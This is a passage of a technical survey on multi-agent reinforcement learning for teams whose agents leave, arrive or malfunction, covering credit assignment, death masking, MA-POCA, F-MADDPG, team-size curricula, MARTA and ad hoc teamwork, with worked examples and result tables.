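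An agent may have to learn from rewards that its team earns after it has left. Cohen and colleagues call this the posthumous credit assignment problem. For example, the agent that kills the green dragon is gone before the team scores. When the agents trained separately with PPO, each agent's experience ended at its own collision. They learned to use a key when they saw one, but not how to make one appear. They solved the game about half the time, when an agent bumped into the green dragon by accident. Their reward then fell during further training, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon.

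Suppose an agent leaves at step t, the team earns a reward of 1 three steps later, and the discount factor is 0.9. One step after the departure, the surviving team's value is 0.9² = 0.81, so a target that bootstraps through the surviving team is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. If the algorithm instead treats the departure as the end of the agent's episode, the target is only the immediate reward, 0. If staying safe would be worth 0.5 to the team, only an agent trained on the first target will learn to sacrifice itself.

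### Absorbing states

The usual solution is to keep the departed agent in the model. It enters an absorbing state, where it stays until the episode ends and its actions affect nobody. The number of agents in the model stays fixed, so the Dec-POMDP applies unchanged, and rewards that arrive after the agent's departure can still be credited to its last action. The StarCraft benchmark represents dead units by vectors of zeros. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes a game that replaces dead players' actions with "do nothing" and continues until everyone has died.

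The same method works for agents that arrive during an episode. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, proved that an environment with a changing number of agents is equivalent to one with a fixed number, provided the number has an upper limit. Their proof adds a "nonexistence" state to each agent's possible states, and agents stay in that state until they arrive.

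In practice, absorbing states tie the critic to a maximum team size and make the algorithm store and process records of agents that no longer do anything. According to Yu and colleagues, an agent is dead in about 20% of the time steps in a typical StarCraft training batch. If more than half the team drops out early, most of the storage and communication can go to absent agents.

The filler also makes the critic harder to train. Cohen and colleagues showed this with a task that did not involve agents, in which a network received up to ten random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75 and had to output their average. One design was a fully connected network with ten inputs, with 0 in each empty slot and the slots in random order. The other used attention, which compares every input with every other and combines them with learned weights, so it can process any number of inputs. They ran each design with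 20 random seeds.

The fully connected network needed more training as the maximum number of empty slots grew, and attention did much better throughout. The task was difficult because the number of empty slots varied. It was trivial with ten real numbers every time, and much easier when the number of empty slots was fixed, because the network then only has to add the inputs and divide by a constant. When that number varies, the network must also work out the divisor. For example, 0.3 and 0.5 sum to 0.8, and 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 sum to 1.6, but both sets average 0.4.

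The choice of filler mattered only if real data could resemble it. Fillers of −1 and 1 worked about as well as 0, but with a filler of 0.4 the network could not solve the task, because it could not distinguish an empty slot from a real 0.4. The comparison favours attention, though, because the attention module finishes by averaging its outputs, which is very close to the task. The experiment shows that filler can slow learning, but not how much it slows a real critic.

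In a real team, an agent's departure can lead to success or failure, so the same filler may also come before very different outcomes. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a different absorbing state for each outcome, but the algorithm may not know the outcome when the agent leaves.

### Death masking in MAPPO

Yu and colleagues met a version of this problem in StarCraft. When an agent dies, the parts of the critic's input that are specific to it, such as its available actions and its distance from others, drop to zero, but the rest of the state does not. The critic seldom trains on such mixed inputs, so its estimates for them are likely to be poor. They compared four ways of handling a dead agent:

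- give the critic zeros and the agent's identifier, which they call death masking;
- leave the critic's input as it is;
- drop all the agent's records after its death, but add the later rewards to its last one;
- give the critic zeros without the identifier.

Death masking worked clearly better than leaving the input unchanged or dropping the records, and it reduced the critic's error on the vast majority of maps. Yu and colleagues reason that a single fixed input for each dead agent makes the critic's task easy, because it only has to learn the average reward that follows that agent's death. The identifier helped most on a map where units take on different roles.

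Dropping the records is correct in theory, but it makes the departing agent's final reward noisy. In the example, the agent would receive a single final reward of 0.729 when it leaves. If the team went on to score only half the time, that reward would be either 0.729 or 0, depending on luck, while a well-trained critic of the remaining team would give a steady 0.365.

A weakness of death masking is that the critic receives the same input after an agent's death whether the agent died to obtain the key or walked into the wrong dragon. It therefore assigns the same value in both cases, unless it is recurrent and retains information from before the death. The learning signal still separates the two deaths because MAPPO's advantage includes later rewards, although it shrinks them by an additional factor λ for each step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 0.95, a reward of 1 three steps later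 adds (0.9 × 0.95)³ = 0.625 to the advantage of the useful sacrifice and nothing to that of the pointless death. This is somewhat less than the true difference of 0.729, but enough to learn from.

### MA-POCA: a critic for the agents that are present

MA-POCA, proposed by Cohen and colleagues, does not use absorbing states. Its actors work as in any CTDE method, and only the critic changes. At each step, an encoder network turns each active agent's observation into a vector. Agents with the same kind of observation share an encoder. An attention layer relates the vectors to one another, and the algorithm averages the results into one fixed-size vector, from which the critic estimates the team's value V. The number of weights does not depend on the number of agents, so the designer does not have to set a maximum.

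The target for V is a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. The estimate that looks n steps ahead is

Gₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(observations of the agents present n steps later),

where r₀ is the reward for the current step. Nothing requires the agents present n steps later to be the ones present now. In the example, G₁ is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and G₄, which is long enough to include the reward itself, is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. The departed agent's last action gets this target, and the agent then produces no more records.

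MA-POCA also gives each agent a baseline, as COMA does, but COMA's calculation needs a short list of possible actions. MA-POCA instead trains a second network to predict the same target as the critic. For agent j, this network receives the observations and actions of the other active agents but only the observation of agent j. Because it doesn't receive agent j's action, its best prediction is the average over agent j's actions, which can be continuous.

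Suppose an agent in Dungeon Escape attacks the green dragon 10% of the time, and the team scores three steps later if and only if it attacks. The baseline is 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.073. The advantage is 0.729 − 0.073 = 0.656 for attacking and −0.073 for any other action. The agent therefore learns to attack, even though it will be gone when the team scores.

Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA with COMA and with separate PPO agents in four environments, with ten random seeds for each method.

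| Environment | Task | Changes in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Push Block | Three agents push five blocks to a goal, and the largest block needs all three | None |
| Simple Spread | Three agents cover three landmarks without colliding | None |
| Baton Pass | Agents collect orbs and press a button that creates the next agent | Agents arrive and can leave |
| Dungeon Escape | Five agents get a key by sacrificing one of them | Agents leave |

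PPO settled on a poor policy in all four environments. In the first two, MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA. In Baton Pass and Dungeon Escape, it learned much faster and its results varied less between seeds. COMA eventually reached the best policy, so absorbing states slowed its learning but did not prevent it from getting there.

The version of COMA in this comparison used the same learning targets and limits on updates as MA-POCA. It fed all the agents' inputs into a fully connected network and filled the slots of absent agents with zeros. The test therefore compares the two critics fairly, but they differ in both the network and the use of absorbing states. The attention critic also learned faster when no agents left, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to its output not depending on the order of the agents. This may also explain some of its larger lead when agents did leave.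 A third critic, with attention and absorbing states, would have separated the two effects.

The evidence for MA-POCA still comes mainly from these four environments. *Multi-Agent Exploration of an Unknown Sparse Landmark Complex via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used it to train four exploring agents, but did not compare it with other ways of handling agents that leave.

### Cutting off only the agent that left

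Lamenza and colleagues handle departures differently in F-MADDPG, the version of MADDPG behind the drone experiment in the previous section. Each record says which drones were active, which the single end-of-episode flag of an ordinary joint buffer cannot do. The target for drone j is

yⱼ = r + γ(1 − dⱼ) Q⁻(next observations and actions of the drones still active),

where dⱼ is 1 if the episode has ended or drone j has just failed, and 0 otherwise. The failed drone's target stops at its last reward, while the survivors bootstrap through the smaller team.

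The critic, however, produces one value for the whole team. If one of the five drones in the example fails, the critic has four targets of 0.729 and one of 0 for the same joint action. The value that minimises the squared error is their average, (4 × 0.729 + 0)/5 = 0.583. This is a fifth too low, and the error affects the survivors' actions as well as the failed drone's. In a team of two, one failure would halve the value to 0.365.

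Lamenza and colleagues saw no sign that posthumous credit caused practical problems in their task, and the way their drones fail explains why. The simulator chooses which drones fail at random after they have acted, so no action changes the chance of failure. If each drone fails with probability 0.002 at each step, the cut-off reduces the value of future rewards by about 0.2% whatever the team does. This is almost the same as lowering a discount factor of 0.9 to 0.898, which hardly changes which joint action looks best.

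The bias would do harm if an agent's own action affected whether it left. Suppose the team can earn 0.729 through a sacrifice or 0.65 by playing safe. The averaged target for the sacrifice is 0.583, so the critic wrongly ranks playing safe higher. The error can also make departures look too attractive. If only penalties lie ahead and the surviving team's next value is −2, the correct target is −1.8, but the average over five agents is −1.44. The drones receive a penalty for each step on which they collect nothing, so drones that could choose to drop out might learn to do so. Giving the departed agent the same target as the survivors, as MA-POCA does, removes the bias.

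A cut-off does less harm when agents leave through mistakes that don't help the team. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) describes a MAPPO system for teams whose agents may drop out after events such as collisions. It combines death masking, an identifier and a flag for active agents with a cut-off in the advantage calculation for inactive ones. Such a system would have trouble learning the sacrifice in Dungeon Escape.

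### What a newcomer is worth

Arrivals raise the opposite question of how much credit the agents already present should get for what a newcomer achieves. In Baton Pass, only the newest agent can collect an orb or press the button, and pressing the button creates the next orb and the next agent. The team earns 1 for each orb, up to 20. Agents that have finished their part get in the way. They can leave through an exit zone but receive no reward for doing so.

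If a new agent collects its orb three steps after its predecessor pressed the button, MA-POCA's target for pressing the button is again 0.729, because the value of the next step is computed for the enlarged team. The predecessor gets this credit even if it leaves immediately. The newcomer's records begin when it arrives, and it needs no credit for earlier rewards. The critic can value the larger team right away, but the estimate will be unreliable until the critic has trained on teams of that size.

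With VDN, a newcomer adds a term to the team's summed value, which also raises the target for the previous joint action. The increase is correct if that action created the newcomer and the newcomer contributes as much as its value suggests. If the newcomer arrived by chance, the increase is noise and does not favour any particular action in the long run.

Some problems consist almost entirely of agents arriving and leaving. To simulate the flow of heat or air, engineers divide space into small elements, and smaller elements give more accurate results but take longer to compute. Yang and colleagues made each element an agent that can stay as it is, split into four, or merge with its neighbours. Splitting and merging both remove the agent that chose them, so the benefit nearly always comes after that agent is gone. Yang and colleagues trained the agents with a form of VDN that sums the values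 of whichever elements exist at each step. Their proof uses the nonexistence state, but the networks never receive it.

Freymuth, Dahlinger and colleagues (2023), in *Swarm Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Mesh Refinement*, object that splitting one team value among the agents gets harder as the mesh grows. They give each element its own reward and let it inherit the values of its successors:

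Vᵢ = rᵢ + γ Σ Mᵢⱼ Vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the agents at the next step, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if agent j came from agent i and 0 otherwise. If an element earns 0.1 by splitting into four successors worth 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. If four elements merge into one, each can inherit a quarter of its value. Freymuth and colleagues found that these local rewards worked better than one global reward, and their method handled meshes with thousands of elements.

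Tracing descent does not always work. *HypeR Adaptivity* (2025) extends the idea to agents that move the corners of elements, but new corners appear at every step, and the paper describes tracking credit through all of them as infeasible. It therefore gives the corner agents a discount factor so small that only the next step matters, which is reasonable because moving a corner has an immediate benefit. Inheritance also requires a known line of descent, but the agent that dies killing the green dragon has no successors, and a newly bought warehouse robot has no predecessor.

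### The newcomer's empty history

An agent that joins partway through an episode has no history. Recurrent MAPPO resets every agent's internal state at the start of an episode, and an agent that arrives at step 40 needs the same reset when it arrives. If the algorithm instead ran the network on filler inputs for the first 39 steps, the agent's behaviour could depend on how long its slot had been empty.

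Even with the reset, a network trained only with agents that started at step 1 has only seen an empty history under start-of-episode conditions. In the warehouse, that might mean clear aisles and robots at their starting positions. A robot that joins at noon starts with the same empty history in a building full of half-finished work. Its current observation may reveal some of the difference, but not that aisle 4 became blocked an hour ago. Training with agents that arrive at different times would teach the network to act without that information.

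An agent that leaves and comes back has a gap in its history. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, distinguish temporary absences from permanent departures, and argue that the gap breaks the link between the agent's earlier actions and later rewards. They trained separate Q-learning agents and MAPPO for 160,000 episodes on a small firefighting task where agents had to leave to refill or repair their equipment, using filler values to keep the inputs at a fixed size. Both methods earned clearly less reward than with a constant team, and their training losses fluctuated more. Across the kinds of change they tested, which also included new fires and changing equipment, training took about 1.2 times as long to converge.

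Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute the loss in performance to misdirected credit, but their experiment cannot separate this effect from the unavoidable loss of having fewer firefighters. Comparing the learned policies with the best possible policy under the same absences would show how much of the loss comes from learning.

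## Training one policy for many team sizes

A policy trained at one team size may work at another, but a designer who expects the team to change can train for it. One way is to train a separate policy for each size and have the remaining agents switch policies when one drops out. Lamenza and colleagues cite a drone system that works like this, and point out that it requires training, storing and choosing among all the policies. The alternative is to train one policy for all sizes, which requires a network that accepts any number of teammates and training that covers the sizes the team will have.

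### Networks that accept any number of teammates

Attention, which MA-POCA's critic uses, provides such a network. Let xⱼ be a vector that describes teammate j, and let sⱼ be a score for how relevant that teammate is to the robot doing the calculation. The network computes the score from learned projections of the two robots' vectors. It then forms

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ) and v = Σ αⱼ xⱼ,

where the sums run over all teammates. The summary v is a weighted average, so it has the same length for two teammates as for twenty.

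Suppose robot 1 has two teammates, and one component of xⱼ is the distance to teammate j. This distance is 2 for robot 2 and 6 for robot 3. If exp(s) is 3 for robot 2 and 1 for robot 3, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the distance component of the summary is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If a fourth robot joins at distance 1 with exp(s) = 4, the network needs no new parameters. The weights become 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and the distance component becomes 2.

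Training code processes data in fixed-size blocks, so it fills the slots of absent robots with zeros. With two teammates and one empty slot whose exp(s) is 1, the distance component would fall from 3 to 2.4, as if a third teammate stood on the robot's own square. A validity mask prevents this by setting the score of every empty slot to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The same mask can hide teammates out of sensor range, so one network can serve for both training and decentralised execution.

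A weighted average of teammates' descriptions does not show how many teammates there are, because two teammates with identical descriptions give the same average as one. Real teammates usually differ in position, but if the policy depends on the number of teammates, the designer may have to supply that number separately.

Attention also lets the parts of the system that exist only in training handle varying numbers of agents. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave MADDPG's critic two levels of attention. One condenses what a single agent observes, and the other condenses the observations and actions of all the other agents. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used attention in QMIX's hypernetwork to produce a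 set of mixing weights for each agent present, so an added agent gets its own set.

Graph networks are the main alternative. Each agent combines vectors only from the agents it is linked to and repeats this over several layers, so information travels one link per layer. Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues (2025) write in *MAST* that with many layers, the agents' vectors tend to become alike, and that information from distant agents has trouble getting through the intermediate ones. Their network uses attention among robots that exchange vectors and positions during execution, and each robot attends only to others within a certain distance. With this limit, policies trained in medium-sized teams also worked in larger ones.

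Some designs need neither. The drones in *Multi-source Plume Tracing via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) use a recurrent network that processes each teammate's data in turn and produces a fixed-size vector, although the result can depend on the order. A plain average is simpler, but it did much worse than attention in Iqbal and colleagues' StarCraft tests.

### Growing the team in stages

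Long and colleagues trained large teams gradually, using networks whose design doesn't depend on team size. They trained a small team with MADDPG, doubled it by cloning every agent, trained the larger team, and repeated the process. Each agent had its own actor and critic, so an agent and its clone could learn different policies.

The agents that do best in a small team are not always the best starting point for a large one. The full method therefore keeps several groups of agents for each role. Two groups, A and B, can form a double-sized group in three ways: A with A, A with B, and B with B. A game with two roles, such as sheep and wolves, therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The method trains all nine in parallel and keeps the two best groups for each role.

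In the sheep-and-wolves game, the population grew from 3 sheep and 2 wolves to 24 and 16. At the largest size, sheep trained with the full method earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Cloning without selection helped little at 6 sheep and 4 wolves, but helped more as the population grew. The full method stayed ahead when Long and colleagues cloned the final agents once more and ran them at double the size without further training. Every agent in these games had a full view, so the results do not show that the approach works with short-range sensors.

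*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses a more cautious curriculum to train teams of more than four agents to retrieve pellets. Two agents learn together, and then others join one at a time. Each newcomer learns from scratch while the older agents' policies stay fixed, so its learning problem is stationary, but the older agents cannot adjust to it.

Tang, Xu and Wang (2022), in *Transferable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Participating Agents*, aimed to avoid training the newcomer from scratch. Their agents share an attention network and a small number K of output blocks. Each agent's policy is a weighted average of the K blocks, and only the weights and an identity vector are specific to that agent. With two kinds of agent and K = 2, a newcomer has to learn two weights for its actor, two for its critic, and its identity vectors. Everything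 else stays frozen while it learns them.

Tang and colleagues tested this in a game where red and green agents had to find the homes of their own colour. After 150,000 episodes with two agents of each colour, they added one or two more of each. The enlarged teams reached high rewards after about 1,000 more episodes, whereas a new model needed more than 100,000. Counting the original 150,000 episodes, this approach might not reduce training at all if the final team size is known from the start. When a red agent left, the others ignored its slot and kept a high reward. A new model took 70,000 episodes to match it.

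The newcomers' learned weights showed that red agents relied on one block and green agents on the other. This also explains why a newcomer must resemble an agent already in the team, which is the method's main limit. Without identity vectors, rewards did not improve.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a hypernetwork to give agents that join a team new policies, drawn from a learned range of behaviours. Performance stayed stable at team sizes inside and outside the training range, while competing methods, which had to fill the extra places with copies of trained policies, stagnated or got worse.

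### Mixing team sizes from the start

Iqbal and colleagues trained on all team sizes at once. Their method, REFIL, is designed to help agents recognise situations that recur at every size. In football, for example, an attacker who has only the goalkeeper to beat can ignore everyone else, whether there are five players on each side or eleven.

For each training episode, REFIL splits all the agents and objects at random into two groups. Each agent then estimates one value from its own group and another from the entities outside it, in addition to its ordinary value. For eight agents, this gives 16 extra values, which a mixing network combines into an estimate of the same team value. The training loss is

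L = (1 − λ) L_QMIX + λ L_random,

where L_random is the error of the estimate from the random groups. With λ = 1 the agents learned nothing useful, probably because they act on their full observations and so must also train on them. The random groups play no part in execution.

In StarCraft battles with three to eight units on each side, REFIL did better than QMIX with attention alone. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, found that REFIL gave no consistent gain and took twice the computation.

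Liu and colleagues argued that agents in a changing team need more than their local observations. In a simplified version of their example, any agent may attempt a task, and the reward is the highest skill among those who try, plus 1, minus the number who try. With skills of 3 and 2, the agent with skill 3 should act alone, for a reward of 3. If an agent with skill 5 joins and the agent with skill 3 doesn't notice, both act and the team earns 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 instead of 5. If the new agent later leaves while the others still rely on it, nobody acts and the team earns 1 instead of 3.

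Liu and colleagues added a coach that observes everything and sends each agent a short vector, its strategy, every four steps. The agents act on their own observations and the latest strategy. An extra training objective rewards strategies that can be inferred from the agent's behaviour, which discourages agents from ignoring them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the coach breaks the strict rule of decentralised execution.

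In the main test, agents with different skills collected resources and caught an occasional invader. The agents trained in teams of two to four. In the changing-team test, an agent joined or left every 8 to 12 steps, and the team size ranged from two to six.

| Method | 5 agents | 6 agents | Changing team | Steps with global information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 | – |
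| QMIX with attention | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 | None |
| The same, with a full view for every agent | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 | 100% |
| Coach | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 | 25% |
| Coach, fewer messages | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 | 13% |
| Coach, very few messages | 109.4 | 130.6 | 80.6 | 4% |

To save messages, the coach sends a new strategy only if it differs enough from the old one. Performance held up until the coach was sending about half as many messages, then fell quickly. QMIX with attention, which had no global information, could run at every team size but did worse than a simple rule. A policy that accepts any number of teammates is therefore not enough when the best plan depends on who they are. However, the coach also brings back a central component that can fail.

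### F-MADDPG

Lamenza and colleagues combine size-independent networks with varied training in F-MADDPG, the drone system from earlier sections. All the drones share one actor, which takes as input the drone's identifier, the relative positions of up to 12 uncollected sensors, and the relative positions of up to seven other active drones. An ordinary small network processes the identifier, and a masked attention network processes each list of positions. The outputs have fixed sizes, so the actor can join them and compute a direction and a speed.

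The critic pools each field over the whole team. With five active drones, it receives five actions and up to 60 sensor positions, each labelled with the drone that reported it. The loss averages errors over active drones only, so when three of the eight slots are empty, it divides by five.

The baseline was a version of MADDPG with ordinary networks and −1 in every empty slot. Both systems trained for 25 million steps with one to eight drones and up to 36 sensors. Lamenza and colleagues regularly tested each policy on 100 episodes, counting an episode as a success if the drones visited every sensor in time. F-MADDPG reached 90% success in three consecutive tests starting at 5.3 million steps, and the baseline did so starting at 9.8 million. Both ended near 100%, so the new encoder's clearest benefit was faster learning. The final F-MADDPG policy also completed missions 7.2 seconds sooner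 on average than the baseline's.

A lone drone succeeded 6.5 percentage points less often with F-MADDPG than with the baseline. Two drones averaged 149 seconds per mission, longer than the 119 seconds for one drone. Three drones averaged 85 seconds when each could observe both teammates, but 47 when each observed only the nearer one. A failed mission counts as 500 seconds, so a few failures can raise these averages a lot.

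The policy also worked in teams of up to 20 drones, although it had trained with at most eight. Its average time fell from about 25 seconds with eight drones to 15.5 with 20. The baseline also worked in larger teams, though more slowly, so this ability does not depend on the encoder. Both actors observe only the nearest seven drones, so their input keeps the same shape in larger teams. When Lamenza and colleagues let F-MADDPG's drones observe all 19 others, the times hardly changed.

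### Balancing the team sizes

Drawing every team size equally often gives larger teams more weight in training, because every drone produces experience at each step. With sizes 1 to 8, one step at each size produces 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 agents' worth of experience. Teams of eight supply 8/36 = 22% of it, and single drones supply 1/36 = 3%.

Lamenza and colleagues therefore draw size n with probability

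P(n) = 1 / (nZ), with Z = 1 + ½ + … + ⅛ ≈ 2.72.

The expected contribution of size n is then proportional to n × P(n) = 1/Z, which is the same for every size.

| Team size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draws: chance of this size | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Equal draws: share of experience | 2.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 1/n draws: chance of this size | 36.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
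| 1/n draws: share of experience | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The average team shrinks from 4.5 drones to 2.9, so the same number of simulator steps yields about a third less experience in total.

The calculation assumes that episodes last equally long at every team size. Larger teams tend to finish sooner, which reduces their share of the training data. If doubling the team halved the length of an episode, drawing every size equally often would already balance the data, and drawing size n in proportion to 1/n would favour small teams too much. Late in training with 1/n draws, teams of one and two each supplied more than an equal share of 12.5%, and teams of five to eight each supplied less. The shares were still closer to equal than when every size was drawn equally often.

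The plume-tracing system corrects the imbalance in the replay buffer instead. It sorts experience into buckets by team size, picks a bucket at random, and samples from it. Lamenza and colleagues adapted this to F-MADDPG and compared three policies. The one trained with 1/n draws had the highest or joint-highest success rate at every team size. It beat the policy trained with equal draws and ordinary replay by 3 points on average and by 9.7 points for a single drone. Combining equal draws with bucketed replay also helped, but less.

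One possible reason is that buckets only reuse experience, while drawing more single-drone episodes produces new records. If the buffer stores one record per drone, buckets raise the single-drone share of the training samples from 2.8% to 12.5%, so the algorithm trains on each of those records about 4.5 times as often. The comparison used only one training run for each policy, so it cannot confirm this explanation or show that 1/n draws are better in general.

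### Preparing for failures

Lamenza and colleagues also tested whether drones should experience failures in training. They trained three policies, giving each drone a probability of 0, 0.0005 or 0.002 of failing at each step, and tested each policy at all three levels. Success rates stayed between 98.9% and 99.7%. In tests without failures, the three policies' average completion times were 31.2, 36.2 and 32.9 seconds respectively, so more failures in training brought no consistent gain.

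This makes sense because a team of five that loses a drone becomes a team of four, and the policy was also trained on episodes that start with four. The policy trained only with five drones, which did badly in the earlier failure test, had no such training. A failed drone in this simulator also vanishes completely, so it cannot obstruct the others.

The reported confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs, since each condition had only one run. The simulated drones can change speed and direction instantly. They also share their positions and the list of collected sensors over a reliable link, so both execution and the validity mask depend on communication. In the simulator, a failed drone disappears from the others' inputs at once, whereas a real drone that falls silent may have crashed or only lost its radio.

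A malfunctioning robot is harder to prepare for than a missing one. A correct mask keeps it in the input because it is still present, and training at many team sizes never exposes the policy to a teammate that drives the wrong way. Mguni and colleagues address this case with MARTA, which adds two opponents during training. The Switcher decides at each step whether an agent should malfunction, and which one. The Adversary then chooses that agent's action, either at random or to do as much damage as possible.

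The Switcher gains whatever the team loses, minus a penalty c for each fault. If c is 2, disabling a robot is worthwhile at a busy crossing where the team loses 5 as a result, but not in an empty aisle where it loses 0.5. If c were close to zero, faults would be worthwhile almost everywhere and the team would learn to be too cautious. In a traffic game, the Switcher concentrated its faults at junctions and at entry and exit points. A variant limits the Switcher to a fixed number of faults instead of penalising each one. Mguni and colleagues proved that the learning process converges for exact tables and for linear approximations of the value function, but the proof does not extend to deep networks.

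MARTA leaves the underlying algorithm's networks unchanged. The table shows the average final return and standard deviation over three seeds for QMIX with and without MARTA. In these tests, an agent malfunctioned at each step with probability 0.1 or 0.2.

| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic junction, 6 agents | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Foraging, 4 agents | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
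| Pursuit, 4 agents | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 24.8% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |

The largest percentage gain starts from a very low return, and the gain with eight marines is about the size of the variation between seeds. In the traffic game, MARTA learned more slowly at first. The timing of the faults mattered in the pursuit game, where a Switcher that triggered faults at random did much worse than one that learned when to trigger them. MARTA did about as well as EIR, a method that prepares agents for hostile teammates, when the same agent always malfunctioned, and better when the fault could move from one agent to another.

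These faults can come and go from step to step, so the gains do not show that MARTA would help a team that loses a member for good. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives broader evidence that preparing a team for one kind of trouble does not prepare it for another. It defines robustness as the return a team earns while a disturbance continues, and resilience as the return it earns after the disturbance stops, starting from the disturbed state. For example, a robot needs resilience to finish its work after a collision, even if no further collision occurs.

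The 82,620 experiments covered MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. They included 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Teams that cooperated better under normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Robustness to noisy actions was a poor predictor of robustness to noisy observations, and coping with small disturbances to every agent was a poor predictor of coping with a large one to a single agent. None of the disturbances removed an agent from the team. Even when only one agent's actions were disturbed, that agent still followed its own policy 80% of the time.

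Li and colleagues found that parameter sharing, which F-MADDPG relies on, often reduced performance, robustness and resilience. They suggest that agents with one shared policy implicitly expect their teammates to behave as they do, and so are vulnerable when a teammate behaves differently. They also found that sharing helps when agents are alike, as Lamenza and colleagues' drones are, and they recommend separate networks for agents that differ.

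## Teammates that were not trained together

The teams discussed so far grow by adding copies of known policies or newcomers that learn alongside the others. The warehouse owner may instead buy a fourth robot from another manufacturer, trained separately for the same job. Even a team that has trained at every size can fail with this robot, because joint training teaches agents habits that only their teammates share.

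### Private conventions

Suppose manufacturer A trains its robots together for the wide aisle described earlier, where two robots can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. They learn to keep left. Manufacturer B's robots learn to keep right, which works equally well. The table shows how often each pair passes.

| | Robot from A | Robot from B | Untrained robot, random side |
|---|---|---|---|
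| Robot from A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Robot from B | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A robot from A paired with one from B always collides with it, whereas two untrained robots would pass each other half the time. A third robot from A would fit into A's team immediately. If the third robot comes from B, two of the three possible pairs always collide.

A rule like this is a private convention. Nothing in the task favours it, and an agent can learn it only by training with the others. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* that CTDE produces such conventions because it trains a fixed set of agents together, and that these conventions become liabilities when the partners are unknown.

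One of A's robots could adapt by noting which side B's robot takes at their first meeting and taking the same side afterwards. It would then pass in nine meetings out of ten instead of none. This works only if B's robot keeps to its rule, because if both robots switch sides after every collision, they collide every time.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much private conventions reduce performance when StarCraft teams are mixed. Wang and colleagues trained separate teams with VDN, QMIX, IPPO, MAPPO and independent Q-learning, then formed mixed teams from two algorithms at a time, using every possible split. The table shows average returns for four of the algorithms, out of a maximum of 20.

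| Algorithm | 5 against 6, own team | 5 against 6, mixed | 10 against 11, own team | 10 against 11, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 17.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| QMIX | 17.9 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| IPPO | 16.7 | 10.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| MAPPO | 18.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

Teams trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds also scored lower when mixed, so differences in skill between algorithms cannot explain the whole loss. The loss was much smaller in the larger battle. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues chose tasks where mixing teams clearly lowered scores and dropped at least four where it did not, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

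### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an agent, the learner, that can cooperate with teammates it has not trained with. As Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, the problem assumes that the learner has agreed no strategy with its teammates in advance, cannot control them, and shares a common goal with them, though they may have other aims too. In open ad hoc teamwork, teammates may also enter or leave without notice. Zero-shot coordination is a related problem in which agents must cooperate from their first contact, with no time to adapt.

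The teammates in experiments are more familiar than the definition suggests. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), they have mostly been simple hand-written rules or frozen policies from earlier training, with different styles but the same goal as the learner. Many methods also let the learner train with some of these teammates before the test.

### Graph-based policy learning

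Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, introduced the first algorithm designed for open teams of this kind. Their method, GPL, trains one learner that observes the full state and its teammates' past actions. It has four steps:

1. A recurrent network condenses each teammate's behaviour so far into a vector that represents its type, meaning whatever determines how it acts.
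2. A graph network uses these vectors to predict the probability of each teammate's next actions. It learns from the actions that teammates actually took.
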